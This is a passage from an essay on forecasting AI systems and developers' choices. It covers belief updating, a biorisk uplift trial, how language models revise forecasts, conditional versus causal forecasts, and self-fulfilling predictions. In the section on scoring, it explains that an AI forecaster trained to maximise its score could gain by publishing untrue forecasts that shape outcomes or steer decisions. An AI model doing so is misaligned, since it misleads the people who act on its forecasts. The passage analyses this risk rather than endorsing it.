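The correct answers differ by a factor of 33, but people's answers would differ by a factor of less than three.

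George Wu worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. According to the journal's assessment, people may be drawn towards the average of all the settings they have seen, which would look much like system neglect. Either way, people treat stable and unstable settings too much alike.

A related experiment on forecasting demand, which has been independently replicated, more closely matches the difference between a fixed property and one that keeps changing. In one condition the underlying level of demand never moved, so every surprise was noise and the correct weight on it was zero. In the other, the level shifted often, and the correct weight was 0.94. People in the original study gave surprises a weight of 0.39 in the fixed condition and 0.70 in the shifting one. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 274 students at two universities and reported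 the results in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*. The weights were 0.29 and 0.37 in the fixed condition and 0.79 at both universities in the shifting one.

If forecasters of AI make the same mistakes, they will overreact to one odd result from a frozen model and underreact to clear news that a product has changed. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI systems. Massey and Wu's participants knew the chance of a switch between urns, whereas outsiders have to guess how often xAI will edit Grok's instructions. Developers also choose when to make changes, often in response to the same events that the forecaster is watching. Practice may reduce the errors, but *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) found that experience did not remove system neglect.

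The wording of a question can also affect how far people move. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information and found that they underreacted when asked to infer an underlying state but overreacted when asked to forecast future outcomes. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note a similar split in the wider literature, where surveys of economic forecasts mostly find overreaction and laboratory studies of inference mostly find underreaction.

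A forecaster may be asked about a state, such as whether OpenAI has relaxed its policy, or about an outcome, such as what share of requests ChatGPT will refuse next month. The same news could therefore lead the forecaster to give inconsistent answers to the two questions. It helps to answer both and check that the second answer follows from the first.

### One trial, two forecasts

No study appears to have given the same people the same news and compared how they revised two forecasts, one of an AI system's fixed properties and one of a developer's decision. The AI 2025 survey doesn't allow this comparison, because different people answered before and after OpenAI announced o3.

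The closest available comparison comes from a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the result.

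The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% (about four people) and 6.6% (about five). Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%, and virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. These are the medians for the two quantities:

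| Quantity | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | 27% (2025 trial) | 7% (repeat in 2026) |
| Large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The odds fell by a factor of about five in the first row and 1.5 in the second. The first row compares forecasts for two different trials, so the drop isn't purely a revision. But the repeat would use newer models, which people expected to do better, so the result probably lowered their estimates by more than the table shows.

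The first quantity is nearly fixed, because no later decision by a developer could change how the novices in the 2025 trial had done. Four successes in a group of about 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%, far below 27%, so a large revision was right.

Forecasters had much less reason to change their outbreak forecast. It covered any human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage, including accidents at laboratories. States and trained biologists can cause such an outbreak without a chatbot's help. If 10% of the original risk came from novices who needed AI's help, and this part fell in proportion to their expected success, the total would fall only from 0.3% to 0.28%. A fall to 0.2% would be right if such novices accounted for about 45% of the original risk.

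There is also some evidence that people moved too little. Parry and colleagues asked people to estimate the outbreak risk under various results of a future trial. The median was 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI succeeded, and 0.3% if only 5% did. By those figures, people who had expected 27% to succeed and then learned that 5% had should have cut their risk estimates by more than half. However, the hypothetical questions were about newer models, and medians from different questions need not be consistent with each other.

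The medians also don't show how differently people reacted. Of the 65 forecasters, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They had seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial's result was not the only reason to revise.

The survey can't show how people update on developers' choices, because the risk of an outbreak depends on laboratory safety, government policy and the intentions of the few people who might attempt an attack, as well as on safeguards. The outcome won't show which revision was right either. Two people who put the risk at 0.3% and 0.2% would both expect no such outbreak in 2028, and their scores would barely differ if none occurred.

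### Nine months of news about AI

The eighth wave of LEAP, the panel of AI forecasters, followed the same people for longer. They forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. AI's importance depends on what it can do, what many developers and governments decide, and how people use the results.

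The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individuals moved more than the averages did. While 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

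Oddly, many people moved in opposite directions by more than the difference between credit cards and electricity, even though they had all seen the same nine months of public news about AI. Some may have read the news differently, and others may have answered from scratch without remembering their earlier forecast. The survey can't separate considered revisions from such noise, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

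The same wave shows that measured capabilities can jump too. Experts forecast the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time on METR's benchmark. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so one model covered most of the expected rise with more than seven months left. A forecaster who allowed only small revisions to benchmark forecasts would have got this wrong.

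### A test for too much movement

Researchers can also use Augenblick and Rabin's rule to test forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The excess is the total movement in a series of forecasts minus the fall in uncertainty. A positive average excess over many series is a sign that the forecasts moved too much.

If a forecaster goes from 50% to 70% and back twice, the squared changes add up to 0.16. The forecaster ends up as uncertain as before, so the excess is also 0.16.

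When Atanasov and colleagues ran the test on their tournament, people who made large revisions had an average excess movement of 0.074, compared with 0.006 for people who made small ones. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% has an expected total movement of 0.16, so an excess of 0.074 is nearly half of that amount.

This seems to conflict with their finding that slightly larger revisions would have improved people's last forecasts. But excess movement can come from a bad starting point as well as from overreaction. Suppose someone starts at 10% on events that happen 30% of the time, then moves straight to 0% or 100% when the outcome is known. The expected movement is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1², or 0.25, while the initial uncertainty was only 0.09. The excess is 0.16, even though the forecaster responded correctly to the outcome. The test shows that something is wrong with a set of forecasts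 but doesn't identify the cause.

It also needs many questions when a single decision can cause a large jump. Suppose a forecaster is 97% sure that a developer will keep a policy. There is a 6% chance of an announcement that would rightly lower the forecast to 50%, and otherwise the forecast will rise to 100%. The excess is then:

- with no announcement, 0.03² − 0.029, or about −0.03
- with an announcement, 0.47² + 0.22, or about 0.44

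Weighted by their probabilities, these average to zero, as they should. But a set of 20 such questions has a 29% chance of including no announcements, which would make a perfectly rational forecaster seem to update too little. One or two announcements could make the same person seem to update too much. Decisions by one company also tend to come together, as when OpenAI dropped Sora and adult mode in the same week, so 20 questions about one company provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones.

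### When a steady drift is reasonable

A forecast can keep moving in one direction because the forecaster is updating slowly or simply because a deadline is approaching, and timing mattered in 92% of the tournament's questions.

Drift can also be reasonable without a deadline. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a model has some fault, and a test is right 70% of the time whether or not the fault exists. The test will indicate a fault with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. That result would raise the forecast to 90%, and the other would lower it to 63%. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 80%, but a rise is more likely than a fall. Someone who leans towards a conclusion should expect most new evidence to support it, and should still update when it does.

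A forecaster can tell reasonable drift from sluggishness by grouping past forecasts by probability and checking how often the events happened. If events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time, the drift was probably harmless, but if they happened 95% of the time, the forecaster should have moved sooner. This check has to include the questions where the drift suddenly reversed, because without them every slow climb looks like a mistake.

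### How language models revise forecasts

Forecasters increasingly use language models to read the news for them, so it matters how the models update their forecasts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) introduces EvolveCast, a test that pairs 203 Metaculus questions with 1,613 news items and compares each model's revision with the human crowd's over the same period.

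Most revisions were too small or inconsistent. When the models gave a probability before and after the news, the direction of their revision (up, down or no change) matched the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing would match in 33%. When asked directly for the direction, the best model matched the crowd in nearly 49% of cases. Giving the models all the earlier news as well generally did not help.

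These were small open models with at most eight billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of 2026. They also had to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a move from 55% to 58%. The crowd's revision may also reflect news that the model never saw. The study's running example is whether OpenAI will release GPT-6 by a certain date, which is a developer's decision. But the main results combine questions on all subjects, so they can't show whether models handle such decisions worse than other questions.

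Other studies find the opposite error, overreaction, when models work with numbers or experimental data. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a model that forecast series in which shocks faded at different speeds. When the model revised a forecast up by 10 points, the new forecast was on average about 4.6 points too high if shocks vanished at once and 2.6 points too high if they were permanent. People show the same pattern, overreacting most when the latest reading matters least.

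Larger models may do better on simple cases. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made largely rational forecasts one step ahead, but that their longer-range forecasts had human-like biases.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the excess-movement test to models searching biochemical datasets for the best candidate. The right answers in this task are fixed properties, and the models overreacted to new data. The researchers had to estimate the models' beliefs by having another model read the models' written reasoning, which adds some uncertainty.

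Models can also give probabilities that are too cautious, which is a separate problem from how they revise them. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models avoided probabilities near 0% or 100% even after reading the news and seeing market prices. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely than most. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out the opposite problem, that a model that starts at 100% cannot raise its forecast when it reads supporting evidence, so its response to that evidence cannot be measured.

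One way to avoid some of these problems is to have code do the arithmetic instead of the model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests a version of this. The researchers ask a model to rate how typical a piece of evidence would look if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical it would look if not. Code then turns the two ratings into a likelihood ratio and applies Bayes' rule. The researchers keep the current probability out of the prompt so that it can't influence the ratings. A person can take the same precaution by writing down the likelihood ratio for a piece of news before looking up their last forecast.

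## Forecasting the effect of a choice, and forecasts that change the choice

Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot may want to know how it will behave if its developer adds a safeguard, while the developer, deciding whether to add it, wants to know what effect adding it would have. The answers to these similar-sounding questions can point in opposite directions, because developers tend to add safeguards to the systems that worry them most.

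### Two forecasts about one safeguard

Suppose developers are about to launch 1,000 chatbots, half of them dangerous and half mild. A safeguard halves the chance of a serious incident in the first year, from 40% to 20% for a dangerous chatbot and from 4% to 2% for a mild one. The developers test their chatbots before launch, then add the safeguard to 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the mild ones.

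| | Dangerous | Mild | Incidents | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard | 450 | 50 | 91 | 18% |
| Without it | 50 | 450 | 38 | 8% |

An outsider who can't see the tests would start at about 13%, the overall share of chatbots with an incident. They should raise the forecast to 18% if they learn that a developer has added the safeguard. This conditional forecast is correct, but it would be bad advice because it makes the safeguard seem to more than double the risk.

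A causal forecast estimates what would happen if somebody added the safeguard regardless of how dangerous the chatbot was. Half of the chatbots are dangerous, so the risk would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11% with the safeguard on all of them and 22% with it on none. A developer whose test results show that its chatbot is dangerous can forecast more specifically that the safeguard would lower the risk from 40% to 20%.

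The earlier formula for combining estimates needs the conditional numbers, because a developer's decision is also evidence about its model. With the causal numbers, the formula would give 16.5% here instead of the correct 13%.

To turn conditional forecasts into a causal one:

1. List whatever could affect both the decision and the outcome, such as test results, the kind of users or pressure from a regulator.
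2. For each combination of these factors, forecast the outcome with and without the safeguard.
3. Weight the combinations by how common they are overall, and use the same weights for both forecasts.

The first step is the weak one, because an outsider who doesn't know that a worrying test result exists can't correct for it. The developer can avoid the problem by switching the safeguard on for a random half of its users. Apart from the safeguard, the two halves then differ only by chance, so the conditional and causal answers agree. But a random trial can still miss effects that spread between users, such as a workaround that one group discovers and posts online.

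### Can AI forecasters do this?

Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in November 2026 that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else is true, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The institute's researchers told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on such questions. They also said that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress doesn't work, because the forecaster raises all its AI-related forecasts without working through the implications.

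Causal forecasts are harder to test, since nobody can rerun a year with one decision changed. The institute plans to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to measure the change's true effect and compare it with an AI's forecast. Real companies are harder to predict than a game, but the game could still show whether an AI that is good at ordinary forecasts is much worse at conditional and causal ones.

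AI forecasters may already be quite good at one kind of causal question, predicting the size of treatment effects in economics studies. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the registered plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the effects. The results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. The models' 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time.

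This doesn't contradict the institute's finding, because Vivalt used newer models and a randomised study, in which knowing that people received the treatment tells a forecaster nothing else about them. But a forecaster asked what will happen if OpenAI adds a safeguard has to work out why OpenAI would add it. Vivalt's questions also provide little evidence about rare, severe outcomes, which many AI safeguards are meant to prevent.

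### What safeguards might do to the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked people what safeguards would achieve. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how it would change under various assumptions. These are the experts' medians:

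| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.4% in the last row is for a case where leading models' weights have to stay private, AI companies protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules), and major economies require companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures remove about nine tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. Because the 0.4% covers all of them, an AI company can't use it to work out what its own safeguards would achieve without the screening.

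If the safeguards caused the fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, they would save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.85% of 100,000), which a government could compare with the cost of screening. But the experts may have treated the safeguards partly as evidence about the country adopting them. A country that requires screening may be careful about biology in other ways too, in which case some of the fall would have happened without the safeguards. Or it may have passed the law after a frightening incident, in which case the safeguards reduce the risk by more than 0.85 percentage points.

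AI has already met one of the conditions, matching the virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, though the median respondent didn't expect this until after 2030. The paper adds that models had probably met another condition, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

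Anyone who stood by the 1.5% should then have raised their overall forecast from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group several months later, in connection with the Active Site trial, the median forecast for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. Some of this group may not have known about o3's result. A test may also seem less alarming once a model has passed it and nothing terrible has happened. In that case, either the original conditional forecast was too high or the later forecast is too low, and we can't tell which.

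It is unclear whether AI has met the influenza condition. In the Active Site trial, language models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices in the laboratory. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models could bring people with little training to expert level or beyond on biology tasks done at a computer. Nobody should run a direct test, because it would involve helping large numbers of untrained people to make influenza.

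The effect of the safeguards is even harder to check, because nobody will see what would have happened in 2028 if governments had chosen differently. A year without an epidemic would fit both 1.25% and 0.4%, and an epidemic would favour the higher probability by a likelihood ratio of only about three.

### When publishing a forecast changes the answer

A forecast that helps someone choose between options can also change which option they choose. When it does, the forecaster has to account for the forecast's own effect.

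Suppose a developer reads a respected forecaster's estimate of the chance that its product will cause a serious incident this year. The higher the estimate, the more the developer spends on prevention, so that publishing a forecast of p makes the true probability

0.6 − 0.5p

Suppose the developer reacts to a published forecast p, so that the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% would be right if nobody read it, but publishing it lowers the probability to 30%. If the forecaster publishes 30% instead, the developer does less in response and the probability is 45%. Only a forecast of 40% remains correct after publication, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

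The forecaster could also reach the consistent forecast by trial and error. Starting from 60% and publishing the resulting probability each time gives 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%. The error halves at every step because a one-point change in the forecast moves the probability by only half a point. If the developer's reaction moved the probability by more than one point, the published numbers would swing further and further from the consistent forecast, though the forecaster could still calculate it directly.

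*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to work on economic forecasting that began with Oskar Morgenstern in 1928. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought it into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and gave it that name. Their first example is a bank that predicts a borrower may default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction "performatively stable" if, like the 40% forecast above, it is the best one for the outcomes it brings about. They also proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest outcomes leads to a stable point under certain conditions, mainly that outcomes don't react too strongly to the model. If the forecaster in the example above uses the Brier score, that condition is the same one-for-one limit.

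When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can be self-fulfilling. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how a newspaper's forecast of a bank run changes the probability of one. Customers withdraw more money the more likely a run seems, and if the newspaper publishes 10%, 60% or 90%, that becomes the actual probability. Forecasts of whether AI companies will keep a voluntary safeguard could work similarly. Each company has less reason to keep the safeguard if it expects its rivals to drop it, so a confident forecast in either direction might be self-fulfilling.

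Some forecasts have no value that stays accurate once people act on it, because the reaction is too abrupt. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, the patients get the care and only 20% die. If it predicts 20%, they don't get it and 90% die. A developer that cancels a launch whenever the forecast passes a fixed limit creates the same problem.

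### A good score for the wrong forecast

A forecaster whose forecasts affect the outcome can sometimes get a better score by publishing something untrue. In the example with 0.6 − 0.5p, the honest forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.2400. Publishing 42.5% lowers the true probability to 38.75%, and the expected score improves to 0.2388. The forecast becomes slightly less accurate, but the outcome becomes slightly easier to predict, which affects the score more.

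The temptation is stronger when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. If, for example, publishing p makes the probability of heads 0.6 + 0.2p, the only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 75%. But the best expected score comes from publishing 83%, which raises the true probability to only 77%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule, the kind under which honest forecasts have the best expected score when they don't affect the outcome. In their simulations, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common.

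This is probably a minor worry for most human forecasters. Few of them know how strongly a developer will react, and a gain of 0.0012 is tiny compared with the luck in any one outcome. The problem matters more for an AI system trained on millions of forecasts to get the best possible score, especially if people act on its answers.

### Learning how strongly people react

In practice, the term set to 0.5 in the formula is the hardest to estimate. It is close to zero for most forecasts because nobody who could change the outcome reads or believes them. A forecaster can start by asking who will see the forecast before the decision and whether it would tell them anything new.

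Past cases may not show how strongly developers react to forecasts. Suppose a forecaster issues strong warnings whenever a model's test results are bad, and developers usually delay those models. The warnings may have caused the delays, or the developers may have reacted to the same test results. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that such data generally can't separate the two explanations, but that some features of the predictions make it possible.

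If a forecaster tossed a coin to decide which developers to warn, any difference between the two groups afterwards would show the effect of the warnings. Sorting forecasts into a few levels can also help show a forecast's effect. Two models with nearly identical test results may fall on opposite sides of the line between "medium" and "high", and if developers treat them very differently, the label probably caused the difference. Both methods require a record of what the forecaster said and when.

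The outcome can also change for reasons unrelated to the forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the outcome as a weighted mixture of a part that responds to the prediction and a part that drifts independently. Suppose the developer's reaction, 0.6 − 0.5p, has a weight of 60%, and outside events, such as a new method of attack, have a weight of 40%. If outside events alone would give a probability of 60%, the consistent forecast is about 46%. If a new defence lowers that 60% to 20%, the consistent forecast falls to about 34%, even though the developer responds to warnings as before.

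Lee and Zrnic found that retraining on the latest data works well when outside drift is mild and badly when it is unpredictable. A forecaster who revises an estimate after every incident will have the same trouble if conditions keep changing faster than the forecaster revises. Lee and Zrnic also assume that the same prediction always provokes the same reaction, but a developer might stop heeding warnings after two false alarms, or start after a disaster.

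### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If a forecaster warns that a product will probably cause harm, and the developer fixes it, the warning looks wrong. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this puts experts in an awkward position. Climate scientists, for example, may worry that publishing forecasts that allow for society's response will reassure people and weaken that response. The essay argues that a self-defeating forecast sometimes can't be accurate at all. A reader replied that this is true only when a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden jump in the reaction. If the reaction changes smoothly, at least one forecast will still be accurate after people react to it. The reader is right about the mathematics, but that forecast may still be a poor guide for the person who has to act. A developer that reads "40%" can't tell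 that the figure already assumes its own efforts to prevent harm, and might cut them.

The essay recommends conditional forecasts instead. The forecaster could put the chance of a serious incident at 60% if the developer does nothing and 15% if it adds a particular safeguard. Neither number becomes wrong when the developer reads it and reacts. Conditional forecasts can also show where people disagree, which a single number hides. Two people with very different estimates of AI risk may agree about what would happen without regulation and disagree only about whether governments will regulate.

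Conditional forecasts also have drawbacks. The forecaster can be scored only on the branch that happens, and readers may mistake a conditional forecast for a causal one. Hudson also points out that a forecaster can use conditional forecasts to steer the decision. Suppose the hospital in the intensive care example asks for forecasts both with and without extra care. The honest answers are a 90% risk of death without it and 20% with it, so the hospital would provide the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.16. If the forecaster falsely says that care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it. The forecaster is then scored only on the accurate 90% forecast, which has a better expected score of 0.09, and the false forecast is never tested.

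Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others. Making the outcome more predictable then helps them all equally, so none gains by it. Hudson proved that this makes honest forecasts an equilibrium and leads the decision-maker to the best option, assuming the forecasters all know the true probabilities. Outside forecasters of AI behaviour don't know them, and several may share the same blind spot. People may also have stronger reasons than a score to skew their forecasts, such as wanting a launch to go ahead or to be stopped. A second opinion from someone with different interests also helps with that.

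### The slowdown exception

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. In the same post they call for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing of AI development, so their forecast depends on how people respond to warnings like theirs.

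Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote two endings for *AI 2027*, one in which companies race and another in which they slow down, and said that their aim was accuracy rather than advice. By July 2026, the group was recommending an international deal and a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

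The exception makes it reasonable to both forecast 2027 and campaign against it. If the campaign persuades companies to pause, the forecast becomes void rather than wrong. But the exception could also give the forecasters an excuse for a wrong forecast. A company might hold back one model for three months because of a safety concern, and people could then argue about whether that was "substantial". Anyone who wants to score the forecast should decide in advance what counts, such as only a pause of at least six months by two of the three leading developers.

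Readers may also drop the condition when they repeat the forecast. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, a 20% chance of a slowdown, and a 5% chance of the AI arriving despite one. The overall probability is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagreed with the AI Futures Project and put the chance at somewhat below 50%. He also noted that collective action to slow AI down would delay its arrival. If his figure allows for that possibility, he and the AI Futures Project may disagree less about the technology than a reader would infer from their numbers.

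Conditional and causal forecasts differ here too, because people are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing quickly. Suppose fast and moderate progress are equally likely, and that without a slowdown the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 80% under fast progress and 30% under moderate progress. If the chance of a slowdown is 40% under fast progress and 10% under moderate progress, then learning that no slowdown happened makes fast progress less likely, and the conditional forecast is 50%. The causal forecast, for a world in which nobody can slow AI down, is 55%. A government that wants to know what a slowdown would prevent should start from the causal forecast.

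If companies slow down in 2027, it will be hard to say whether this forecast helped to cause it, because the people who could order a slowdown can also read the forecast's largest single source of evidence, METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. The forecast could even have the opposite effect, by persuading a rival or an investor that they need to move quickly.
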